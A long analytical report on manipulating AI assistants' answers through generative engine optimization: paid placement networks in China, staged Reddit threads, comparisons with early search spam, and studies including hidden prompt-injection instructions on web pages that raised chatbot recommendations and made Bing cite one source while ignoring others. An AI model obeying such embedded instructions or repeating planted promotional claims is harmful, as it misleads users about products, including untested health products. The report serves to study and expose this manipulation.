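A moderator of r/biohackers told 404 Media about a more laborious attempt. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After the thread filled with comments, some of which the moderator believes came from bots, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator suspected that the app's makers were behind the post and eventually deleted the thread.

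## Paying a vendor for a place in AI answers

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV featured a fictitious smart wristband called the Apollo-9 on its annual consumer-rights show. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* reprints CCTV's account of how an industry insider got AI assistants to recommend it.

The insider bought a program, the Liqing GEO Optimization System, on a shopping site and typed in a description of the Apollo-9 wristband, which supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and a battery with "black-hole-level" endurance. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then opened blogging accounts that the insider had prepared and published two of the articles. Two hours later, the insider asked an assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. The assistant repeated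 the claims about the sensors and the battery and concluded that the wristband would suit older people and health enthusiasts.

Up to this point the demonstration resembled Germain's hot-dog hoax, with software doing the writing and posting. The insider then had the program publish 11 articles over three days, eight of them posing as expert reviews, and asked AI assistants to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming the Apollo-9. Two of them recommended it, near the top of their lists. Guerra and colleagues had only asked about their planted topics directly. This result is more worrying because a shopper who had never heard of the Apollo-9 could have ended up looking for one.

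CCTV didn't name the two assistants or say how many assistants and attempts the test involved. The insider knew the trade and had accounts ready, so this didn't test what a beginner could do. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) says the recommendations came within hours, but by CCTV's account they took three days. ByteDance told the press that its assistant Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said such methods hadn't affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That could be true even if the broadcast was accurate, because planted articles change what an assistant reads without changing the model.

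Another Chinese report, *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026), described a similar test in February. A reporter invented a smart cup whose brand name sounds like the Chinese for "all fake". Within hours, several assistants recommended it and added false shop prices.

### What $14 bought

Liu and colleagues, the Fudan University team who had planted posts by hand, also paid a vendor to do it. They invented a scientific imaging technique, with abbreviations and precise statistics as markers, and checked that ten AI search platforms and three search engines returned almost nothing about it. They then approached the vendor, posing as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication.

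The vendor asked the team which assistants it wanted to target. It offered a self-service package for $70, a managed one for $140 a year, or posting priced by platform. The team chose the cheapest option, at $14.

The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. The researchers opened every post without logging in to check that it was public. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated markers in its answer.

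For about $1.08 per post, the vendor supplied the rewriting and the accounts. The accounts were probably worth more than the rewriting, because they already had a history of posts about unrelated commercial subjects and let the buyers skip the follower and identity requirements the team had run into on Toutiao and Sohu.

This test involved one vendor and one topic, and one assistant cited a post, so it doesn't give a success rate for paid placement. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers asked about a technique that nobody else had written about, and Doubao had picked up one of their own free posts within a day in the earlier experiment. The vendor may have had no more influence over Doubao than the researchers did, but it saved them time and the trouble of building up accounts.

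The buyers could delete the articles they had published themselves, but they could only ask the vendor and the sites to delete these 13 posts.

### What vendors charge and promise

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers of generative engine optimization (GEO), eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language market. Advertised entry prices in China ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month. The English-language providers asked for $29 to $2,500 a month. Some providers gave no price. Advertised client numbers ranged from five to more than 800. These figures come from the vendors and are not evidence that the service works.

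A $29 monthly subscription to an English-language provider also buys a different service from the one the Fudan team bought for $14. The paper's table lists six providers that advertise spreading content across many platforms, though its text gives the number as three. All six serve the Chinese market. The English-language providers in the survey mainly help a company track how often assistants mention it and write better material.

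One vendor, identified only as Mr Wang, told CCTV that his company had served over 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. He said the assistants change every week, so his company has to keep publishing. A cheap batch of posts might therefore get a client into a single answer, but staying among the recommendations means continuing to pay. Part of the money goes to the websites that carry the articles. The operator of the Liqing software said some of these sites publish hundreds of paid articles a day and charge tens of yuan, or several dollars, for each.

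Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that many buyers of these services are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms and are unlikely to appear in an assistant's answers unprompted. The article says sellers of health products, therapy devices and cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and their industries have loose standards. A vendor's employee told the newspaper that assistants give more weight to paid articles on news sites, but that blogging accounts are cheaper and accept material the news sites would reject.

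### Tracing a network from two articles

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade on a much larger scale in *GEOHUNTER*. They ordered two articles about a made-up company from a commercial vendor and noted which accounts published them. One was on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a news platform.

A paid article has to name the client, so the researchers looked through everything else on the two accounts for the names of little-known brands. They searched the sites for those names and found other accounts promoting the same brands. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then collected new brand names from the accounts in the network and searched again. They also added a third site,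 Baijiahao, owned by the search company Baidu.

This process found 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected the articles from about 2,000 of them and excluded a few genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts and 466,357 promotional articles, or placements.

The researchers call the placements "inferred" because the only two they know for certain were paid for are the ones they ordered themselves. In 11% of the placements, the title names an identified client. To label the others, the researchers relied on the format of the title, a program trained to recognise promotion, or the account's history. A person who checked 153 of the Bilibili articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

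In a sample of 72 accounts, the rule was right about 92.3% of those it accepted, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because 65 of the 72 belonged to the network, so accepting all of them would have scored 90%. The rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts. Coordinated posting also doesn't show who owns the accounts, and several agencies could be behind them. On the other hand, the search probably missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have found. The total number of placements is rough, but more than 300,000 would remain even if a third were mislabelled.

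These accounts have few followers (the median on Bilibili is nine), so their articles can only reach customers through search engines and assistants. About two-thirds of the accounts in the main Bilibili group published a placement as their first article. Many of the accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they repost real news between the promotions.

### Rankings with the client on top

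The network most often publishes ranked lists. The title is a question a shopper might ask, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and the article compares several brands and puts the client first. On the main Bilibili accounts, these lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. About half of the list titles from 2026 include the year, which makes them look up to date.

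Almost all of the network's lesser-known clients sell ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods account for 36% of these clients' placements, health products for 17%, and financial services for 14%. Tang and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of Chinese search spam, which mostly found gambling, pornography and other illicit trade.

Promoting ordinary products in AI answers can still harm people. The health clients include private clinics and a brand of liver pills, and the financial clients include lenders, a cryptocurrency business and a stock-tipping service. One page cited by an assistant claimed that a supplement was 87% better than its rivals at clearing the lungs. Another advised patients to choose a brand such as the client's liver pills and keep taking it. Someone who believes that page might put off seeing a doctor, which is a more serious harm than wasting money because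 of a misleading bicycle ranking.

### How much of what assistants cite comes from the network

In October 2026, the researchers put nine shopping questions, taken from the network's titles, to nine assistants, usually three times each. They were able to retrieve 1,580 different pages cited in the answers, and they counted the network's share in three ways.

| What counts as a network page | Share of cited pages | Main source of error |
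|---|---|---|
| A network account published it | 4.5% | Misses copies on other sites and accounts not yet found |
| The above, or the title or byline matches the network's | 7.2% | Still misses rewritten copies and unknown accounts |
| The above, or the page names the client | 20% | Includes genuine news and reviews |

The true share probably lies between 4.5% and 20%. The lower count is too narrow, and the higher one is too broad because it would include a newspaper's honest review of a client's bicycle. Even the 4.5% includes a few pages by real news outlets, and drops to 3.9% without them. The researchers asked only questions that the network was targeting, so its share of all the pages assistants cite must be far lower.

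The shares also differed widely between assistants. Baidu's Wenxin had the highest share on every count, from 18% to 38%, largely because it often cites Baidu's own Baijiahao. The evidence for ChatGPT is too weak to support Tang and colleagues' claim that all nine assistants cited the network's articles. None of the 134 pages ChatGPT cited came from a known account or matched a known title or byline, and its 16% on the broadest count consists entirely of pages that name a client. The team also tested ChatGPT through a programming interface with GPT-4o models from 2024, so current users may see different results.

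### Did the placements get clients recommended?

The researchers then picked 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's type of product, three times each. The answers named the client 52% of the time. For comparison, they named a leading brand in the same category but outside the network 68% of the time.

The apparent success of these little-known brands may not be due to the placements. The comparison with a category leader shows only how often assistants name a famous brand. Measuring the placements' effect would require knowing how often assistants would have named the same 14 clients without them, and nobody asked the assistants before the campaigns began. Some clients have genuine coverage that could explain why they appear. Clients who got nothing from their placements may also have stopped paying, which would leave the more successful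 ones in the sample.

Across the 14 clients, how often AI answers named a client had no significant relationship with its number of placements in the previous year (a correlation of −0.26, p = 0.37), and a separate test of 40 other clients also found no relationship. If placements caused the recommendations, clients with more of them should generally have been named more often. The type of product mattered much more than the number of placements. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food.

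Even the gap between 52% and 68% is uncertain, because the 334 answers cover only 14 questions. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the difference could be anywhere from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 points in the clients' favour.

Some evidence, however, suggests that getting onto a cited page helps. In the earlier set of nine questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited at least one page that named it, and 15% of the time when they cited no such page. But a well-known brand would naturally appear on more pages and in more answers, which could also explain the gap.

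A distinctive claim is easier to trace than a brand name. Since June 2024, 188 accounts have published 1,185 placements for one bicycle brand. Many of these placements describe the industry as having "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of its three answers, and about half of the source pages for its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. The phrase is a rough marker, but the researchers didn't invent it and can't tell where it started. The Fudan purchase is better evidence of cause and effect because no one else had ever used its markers, but it covers only one answer.

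Customers are in a worse position to judge. According to Beijing Youth Daily, a vendor typically asks an assistant the same question before and after the campaign, and it counts as basic delivery if the brand appears only in the second answer. But when Tang and colleagues asked the same assistant the same question three times, the answers were consistent in whether they named the client in only 71% of cases. A brand can therefore appear in the second answer even if nobody has published anything since the first.

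The vendors do seem to be good at promoting themselves. The network published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services, and when the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes. Hiding bad news seems to be harder. Regulators had penalised the stock-tipping client, and 19 of 25 answers about its reliability mentioned the penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the client.

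### After the exposure

The March broadcast showed viewers how ranked lists worked. On Bilibili, titles containing a ranking fell from 50% of the network's placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles built around a buyer's question, which serve much the same purpose without the word "ranking", rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall.

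The bicycle brand's accounts kept producing rankings until August. In the first days of September, 71 of their 80 new placements took other forms. Many were written as corrections, which warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing. The change coincided with a bulletin in which China's internet regulator condemned malicious GEO marketing. Tang and colleagues can't show that the bulletin caused the change, and the client may have ordered something different.

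Beijing Youth Daily found in June that vendors had also changed their sales pitch, talking less about influencing a model's answers and more about improving the "accuracy" of models' information about a brand. The newspaper concluded that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade.

A filter that looks for ranked lists would have caught much of the network in 2025 but missed much of it a year later. The accounts still posted about the same clients in the same weeks and copied one another's titles, often within an hour, so Tang and colleagues recommend looking for those patterns instead.

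### Peptide sellers on Reddit

Companies have also tried to buy influence over English-language assistants. In late May 2026, r/biohackers restricted posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, partly because of sellers who had tried to do this. Peptides are compounds, often injectable, that people take for muscle growth, weight loss or anti-ageing. The community, which has roughly 830,000 members according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*, still allows discussion of both subjects, but only in weekly threads, where promotion is presumably easier to watch.

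In their announcement, which 404 Media quotes, the moderators attributed the new rule to the growing popularity of peptides and a flood of AI use in the community, as well as to manipulation.

PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Someone posts a vague question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. The thread fills with real comments, which makes an assistant more likely to use it. Brands then add mentions of themselves that look spontaneous. A moderator attributes the practice to agencies. The accounts first post about unrelated topics to look genuine, and some belong to real people whom the companies pay.

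This takes more effort than the Chinese placements, because Reddit users vote on posts and volunteer moderators read them. But a client can leave the work to a vendor such as RedRover, which advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts".

Most of the evidence about these campaigns comes from the moderators, who admit that they rely on pattern recognition and worry about punishing innocent users. Nobody has published a count of the posts, traced a payment or shown that an assistant recommended a particular peptide because of the posts. The Cornell Tech simulation with the fake compound makes it plausible that such posts can work, but it didn't use the sellers' real posts.

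Reddit says it removes this sort of content on a huge scale, using software and human reviewers. The moderators worry mainly about physical harm, because many of the peptides have had little or no testing in humans and teenagers visit the community hoping to grow taller.

### Marketing, hidden advertising and false claims

A company can pay to appear in an assistant without deceiving anyone. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the big assistants' policies in May 2026 and found that companies that sold advertising, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, kept it separate from the answer. GEO can be honest too. A manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications and test results on its own site, in the words customers use, improves an assistant's answers.

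The network's articles are different because they hide that someone paid for them. Chinese law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, so an unlabelled article for a client breaks the law even if every word is true. The articles can also mislead an assistant about how much support a claim has, because accounts with different names can appear to agree independently. Apparently independent agreement worked best in Chen, Ren and colleagues' test.

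Other claims are false, like everything written about the Apollo-9. In one example from Beijing Youth Daily, an obscure liquor brand paid small websites to announce that it had outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several assistants then listed it among the country's top ten.

Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal public relations, told the newspaper that the only test of whether content is "poison" is whether it contains untrue information. That standard would allow an accurate review that was secretly paid for. This seems too lenient, since readers would probably trust the review less if they knew about the payment. But the standard covers the most harmful cases.

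One r/biohackers moderator did not mind brands recommending their products in comments, which companies have always done, but objected to threads that an agency had staged from the start. Paid recommendations can be hard for moderators to identify, however, because they may use the same words as sincere ones.

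## Is it easier than manipulating search rankings was?

Businesses were buying places in search results long before vendors offered them places in AI answers. Some search marketers say assistants are easier to manipulate than Google had become. Whether they are right depends partly on the period they mean, because manipulating a search engine took about ten minutes in 1996 but a lot of money and patience by 2012.

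### How people climbed the rankings

The search engines of the mid-1990s, such as AltaVista and Infoseek, ranked a page largely by the words on it. A site owner could move up by repeating "cheap flights" a few hundred times at the bottom of the page, and could hide the repetition from visitors by matching the text colour to the background. This took a web page and a little HTML. Search engines responded by giving repetition less weight and penalising hidden text. Job applicants who hide white text in their CVs are using the same trick.

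Google, which launched in 1998, also counted links, on the theory that a page is probably worth reading if many other pages link to it. It gave more weight to links from pages that were well linked. Manipulators now had to get links from other people's pages or build many pages of their own. A link farm is a group of sites that exist mainly to link to one another and to paying customers. Its owner has to pay for domains and hosting, and keep the sites from looking too much alike. In April 2012, Google released an update called Penguin that targeted this kind of linking.

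Content farms instead worked out what people were searching for and commissioned a cheap article to match each query. Wired reported in 2009 that the best-known one, Demand Media, was producing about 4,000 articles and videos a day and typically paid writers $15 an article. The writing took little skill, but the business needed capital, search data and a large supply of freelancers. Much of the material had little substance but wasn't false, so Google couldn't simply ban it as spam. Its Panda update of February 2011 lowered the rankings of such sites and noticeably changed the results of about 12% of searches in the United States.

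### A prank that lasted three years and a campaign that ended in days

In late 2003, bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography. Google treated the words in a link as a clue to what the linked page was about, so it soon ranked the biography first for that phrase. Coordinated linking like this became known as a Google bomb. It was free and didn't require access to the White House's website. Each blogger only had to add one link, but the organisers had to persuade enough bloggers to do it.

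By 2005 the biography also came first for the single word "failure". Microsoft's search engine instead ranked the film-maker Michael Moore's site first, according to Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A “Prank” And Not Web’s Opinion, Says Google*. Google left its result alone for more than another year. *Googlebombs Away* (Bryant, 2007) quotes the company's explanation that such pranks hadn't been a high priority because they were usually for phrases "well off the beaten path".

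In January 2007, Google announced that better analysis of links would reduce the effect of many of these Google bombs (Google, 2007). People who searched for the phrases would mostly get articles about the prank instead. Google said the change was small, since there were fewer than a hundred well-known ones.

The fix also ran only when Google's staff started it by hand, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bomb Defusing Has Two Algorithms* (2009). One program detected bombs and weakened them, and another searched the whole index for more. Some people were sorry to see the bombs go, including a reader who called them "a piece of Democracy on the Web" in a comment on *Detecting Googlebombs*, a post by the Google engineer Matt Cutts.

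The other case was commercial. For several months up to February 2011, the American department store J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google's results for searches as broad as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". The New York Times asked a search specialist to find out why. He found that phrases such as "evening dresses" linked to Penney's site from 2,015 pages, many of them on sites that had nothing to do with clothes. Penney said it knew nothing about the links and dismissed its search consultants.

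When the newspaper showed Google the evidence, Google demoted Penney's site by hand. The site's average position across 59 searches fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February.

The bloggers' prank lasted years longer than Penney's much larger campaign, apparently because Google didn't think the prank mattered. Publicity prompted Google to act against Penney, and it also seems to have ended most of Germain's hot-dog answers. In both periods, how long a manipulation lasted depended heavily on whether anyone at the company was paying attention.

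### What "easier" could mean

Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* ("Influencing chatbots' answers can be simple", 2026) points out that a page of Google results has ten links while a chatbot gives one answer. Whoever gets into that answer may therefore have more influence. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that manipulating chatbots is easier than manipulating search rankings was.

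Il Post also describes companies that publish "best of" lists with themselves at the top. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has published at least 60 of these lists, and the project-management company ClickUp has published almost 300. The search-marketing company Ahrefs calculated that such lists make up 44% of the pages AI assistants cite. That figure presumably applies to questions about products, since most other questions have no ranked list to cite.

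A list like this takes almost no effort to write, which supports the marketers' claim. But Shopify can publish it on a famous site that search engines already rank highly. A new shop that published the same list on a new domain wouldn't have that advantage.

It is also fairer to compare AI assistants and search engines at similar ages. In 2023 Bing's chatbot followed an instruction in white text, much as a search engine of 1996 would have counted keywords in white text. Both were new and rather easy to fool. But a manipulator in 1996 had only to fool a simple ranking formula. Bing's chatbot got its pages from a search engine that had been filtering spam for years, so a manipulator had to get past that filter before the chatbot would read the page.

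| | Early search (1990s) | Early AI search (2023–24) | Ordinary search now | AI search now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any web page | A page that search already returns | An established site, or an account on one | The same, though the page needn't rank first |
| Money | Almost none | Almost none | Little for obscure topics, a lot for popular ones | From nothing to thousands of dollars a month |
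| Time | Minutes, plus a wait for indexing | Minutes, plus a wait for indexing | Days for obscure topics, often months for popular ones | Hours or days for obscure topics, uncertain for popular ones |
| Knowledge | A little HTML | Plain writing and some SEO | Considerable, and Google keeps changing the rules | Choosing the right site and question matters more than writing well |
| Reliability | High until the engine changed its formula | High in some tests, but only once the page had been found | Low for popular topics, but positions are fairly steady | Varies with the assistant, the wording and the day |
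| What the user sees | A list of pages | One answer, perhaps with citations | A list of pages, often below an AI summary | One answer, usually with citations and occasionally a warning |
| Defences | Few | Old ones for search, new ones for the model | More than 25 years of work against spam | The search defences, plus newer and less even ones |

For obscure topics, the two right-hand columns differ less than the publicity about assistants suggests. Nobody else had written about the South Dakota hot-dog championship, so Germain's page would very likely have come first on Google as well. His hoax is therefore weak evidence that assistants are easier to fool than a search engine. But the two present information differently. Guerra and colleagues point out that a page of links lets people notice when the results are an odd mix with no reputable source among them, while a fluent answer hides this.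 A person who searched Google would have seen that the praise for Germain came from his own website.

For popular topics, it also matters how long a result lasts. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an audit that ran the same searches two months apart. The pages in Google's ordinary results overlapped by 45%, while the pages cited in its AI Overviews overlapped by only 18%. This suggests that a place in an AI answer is easier to lose than a high ranking, even if it may be easier to get.

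Marketers may also overestimate how easily they can influence AI assistants, because use of the assistants has been growing so fast. Martinez describes a website that rewrote some of its pages to suit assistants. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it hadn't rewritten also rose 3.5-fold. A more careful analysis estimated that rewriting increased visits about 1.8-fold, and a further check could not rule out chance as the explanation for even that increase (p = 0.16).

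### What happens once the model has the page

The best evidence for the marketers comes from experiments in which researchers made sure the assistant would read the page. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas and colleagues made up several cameras, gave each a web page and asked Bing's chatbot in 2024 to choose between these cameras and real ones from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when its page was an ordinary advertisement. When the page also contained a hidden one-sentence instruction, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

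A page could also damage a rival, which is difficult in ordinary search. The researchers put an instruction on one page telling Bing to cite one invented newspaper and ignore the others. This worked up to 25% of the time, and in 80% of the successful cases Bing never mentioned the page containing the instruction. It worked best when that page came last in the search results, which would be a disadvantage in ordinary search.

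Then the researchers let several sellers cheat at once. Whatever the others did, each seller got more recommendations by attacking than by staying honest. But as more sellers attacked, recommendation rates fell, and all of them ended up worse off than if nobody had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several sellers attacked. So a trick's early success doesn't predict how well it will work once competitors copy it, and they have a reason to copy it anyway.

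These were mostly prompt-level attacks on 2024 systems, and developers have since trained models to resist hidden instructions. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named generative engine optimization, tested ordinary rewriting instead. The researchers took questions from a collection of 10,000 and gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways, such as adding statistics or simplifying the language, and measured how much of the answer came from that page.

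Their main measure counts the words in sentences that cite the page, and gives more weight to sentences near the start:

visibility = sum of (words in each citing sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

A sentence at the beginning counts in full, and one at the end counts about 37% as much. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages shared 100 points. An unchanged page scored 19.3 on average, and adding quotations raised this to 27.2, an increase of 41%. The common marketing claim that GEO can improve visibility by 40% comes from this result.

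The 41% increase is in the share of the answer given to a page the model was already reading, not in the number of people who will see the page. Repeating keywords, which worked on search engines in 1996, lowered the score to 17.7.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the one ranked first lost 30.3%. They see this as good for small businesses that can't compete for links. It would be equally good for a small site that publishes false claims, since the method works whether or not the added material is true.

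### Rewriting a page or raising its rank

Later tests found that rewriting pages helped much less. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 16,000 documents in six areas, including shopping, books and news. It measured whether the model cited the page earlier in its answer, rather than counting words. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, all in shopping or video games. None of the methods worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

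Moving a page up the list that the model received had a much larger effect than rewriting it. For shopping questions, the best rewriting method moved a page up by 0.36 places on average in the model's answer, while putting the unchanged page first in the list moved it up by 2.77. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than writing for the model.

That is probably right, but the experiment favors SEO because it compares successful SEO with an attempt at rewriting. The researchers placed the page first, whereas a real company might spend months on SEO and never get there. The experiment also covers only honest rewrites, so it doesn't show that lies or hidden instructions would fail.

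Like Nestaas and colleagues, Puerto and colleagues looked at what happens when competitors copy a method. They found that the benefit shrank steadily as more pages adopted it and was close to zero once all of them had, since one page can only move up a list if another moves down. The sellers in Nestaas and colleagues' 2024 experiment ended up worse off than when they started, because the assistant also recommended fewer products.

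Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) included the missing search stage in *SAGEO Arena* by building a small search engine covering 171,003 real web pages. One program found candidate pages, another ranked them, and a model wrote an answer from the top-ranked ones. The researchers picked pages that had reached the model, rewrote them using ten methods and ran the same 2,700 questions again.

On average, rewriting the main text cut the pages' presence among the top 20 search results by 9% and among the final ten by 16%, and the model cited them 6% less often. Some methods had replaced common words with impressive ones, such as "sleeping" with "somnolence", a word people don't search for.

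Part of the fall comes from the design. Every page started in the final ten, so no edit could improve on that, and any edit might have knocked some pages out. The first program also matched keywords quite literally. When the researchers used one that compares meanings, the pages' presence in the top 20 fell by only 2%.

Some methods in the study did help. Rewriting only the title, headings and other labels that search engines read raised presence in the top 20 by 22%. A method tailored to each stage raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%. So a person who understands both search engines and language models can gain something, though 8 percentage points is a modest gain for the expertise required.

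In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the test to real web pages and current assistants. They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, all describing the same product with the same specifications. One page was plain, and the other five were rewritten using different methods. They then gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

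A method called CORE came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. Random choice would have put each method first about 17% of the time. ChatGPT usually put the plain page last or nearly last. This looks like a strong result for the marketers, and it is far stronger than anything in *C-SEO Bench*.

One reason is that the six products were identical, so the assistants had little except the wording to judge them by. In a real market, a better or better-known product can win despite a dull description. CORE also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers showed it how ChatGPT had ranked its losing pages and let it revise them before the test. Its score on ChatGPT therefore shows what someone can do by repeatedly adjusting a page against known rivals. Three of the six researchers had helped develop CORE.

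The success was also fragile. When the researchers listed the pages in one fixed order for every brand, CORE's share on Gemini fell to 24%, and reversing that order raised it only to 29%. When they gave Claude the same descriptions as plain text, it ranked CORE's version last on average. Even in the main test, any two of the three assistants agreed on the best page for only 49% to 66% of brands. Kong and colleagues conclude that some of the overall advantage survives on the live web, but most of the gains for individual brands don't.

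The researchers also checked the rewritten descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support. All 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics contained unsupported numbers, such as an invented 18% improvement in heat retention. That method comes from the 2023 GEO work and is standard advice. A business that has a chatbot follow it could unintentionally publish false claims.

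### The page still has to be found

The main objection to the marketers' claim is that AI search gets its pages from a search index. If a page is missing from the index or ranked far below everything else, the model never reads it, however well it is written. On this view, manipulating AI search is ordinary search manipulation with an extra step at the end.

All these experiments skipped or simplified the task of getting a page into the search results. Aggarwal and colleagues provided the top five results, and Kong and colleagues provided the page addresses. Nestaas and colleagues told the chatbots to search the researchers' own site because their test pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. One of their attacks worked without naming a site. They added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that page was already among the top results for the laboratory's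 name. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies that reliably and lastingly made pages easier to find across platforms.

The survey also describes a study that shows how hard it is for companies to be found by customers who don't already know their names. It covered 112 start-ups, which presumably wanted attention. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when the question named them, but mentioned them only 3.3% of the time when the question just described the kind of product. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.3%.

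An unknown brand can still get recommended. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products, much as the Apollo-9 wristband got onto two assistants' lists. These successes give little indication of how many other attempts failed.

A page does not have to reach the top of Google for an AI assistant to use it, though. In one audit that Martinez cites, 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten for the same search, and 27% were missing from the top 100. Xu and colleagues found a smaller share missing from the top ten. One likely explanation for why assistants use lower-ranked pages is that they write their own narrower searches. A page that ranks 150th for "best running shoes" might rank second for "running shoes for wide feet on gravel". A manipulator's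 page therefore has more chances to be found than the ordinary results suggest.

The two-part formula for planted comments needs one more factor here, since an assistant may not search at all:

chance that the assistant searches × chance that it retrieves the page × chance that it uses the page

In one audit in Martinez's survey, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of runs, so a new page, however good, could have influenced at most about 42% of the answers.

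The formula also explains why Germain could fool two companies' assistants with one page while Liu and colleagues got no citations from 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog. All three chances were high for Germain because his question was so odd that the assistants had to search, search engines had probably already indexed his website, and the assistants had no other source to use. The WordPress posts most likely failed at the second step, and if search engines hadn't indexed the blog, all 40 failed for the same reason.

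The WordPress posts also competed with other pages about the same destinations, but that probably wasn't the main problem, because the pages that Guerra and colleagues didn't submit to Google failed even without competition. Submitting a page is free, and within two days Google had indexed the ones they did submit. For an obscure topic, then, a beginner can get a page indexed once they know to submit it.

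For a popular topic, non-experts would need a reputation built over years, or they would have to borrow someone else's. Manipulating AI search with a borrowed reputation does seem easier than manipulating Google was. According to Il Post, Google began to favour Reddit in its results partly because so many other sites were written to exploit its rankings, and conversations between real people seemed more trustworthy. That made Reddit a convenient target for people trying to manipulate AI assistants. Few people would have scrolled down to a stranger's comment near the bottom of a popular thread, even if the thread was on Google's first page, but an assistant that reads the thread can include the comment in its answer.

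## Does ease make the threat severe? The dispute over the Pravda network

Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax was easy but did almost no harm, because hardly anyone asks about its subject. A much harder manipulation that fails 99 times in 100 could do more damage if it affected the answers to a question millions of people ask.

### From a false answer to a harm

Severity depends on how many people try a manipulation, how often they succeed, how many users ask the affected question, how many of those users believe the answer, and what happens to them if they do. For a single false claim, three of these multiply together:

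people misled = people who ask × share of answers that repeat the claim × share of readers who believe it

The numbers in this example are made up.

| | Invented supplement | Contested political claim |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask in a month | 200 | 500,000 |
| Answers that repeat the false claim | 40% | 1% |
| Readers of those answers who believe it | 50% | 20% |
| People misled in a month | 40 | 1,000 |

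The supplement seller's claim gets into answers 40 times as often, but the political claim misleads 25 times as many people. Harm per person could change the ranking again. If one in ten of the 40 people misled about the supplement damages their liver by taking it, four people fall ill, while most of the 1,000 misled by the political claim may never act on it.

Ease matters mainly because it affects how many people try. If 1,000 sellers each invented a supplement, they would mislead 40,000 people a month in total. A thousand campaigns about one political claim wouldn't add up in the same way, because they would compete for space in the same answers.

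Outsiders can estimate how often AI assistants repeat a claim by putting questions to them, and most studies use this method. But only the companies that run the assistants know how many users ask each question, which makes it hard to settle the dispute over the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that has published millions of articles.

### NewsGuard's audits

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of websites that look like ordinary news outlets and mass-translate material from pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, drew attention to it in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They wrote that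 the network published on this scale to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

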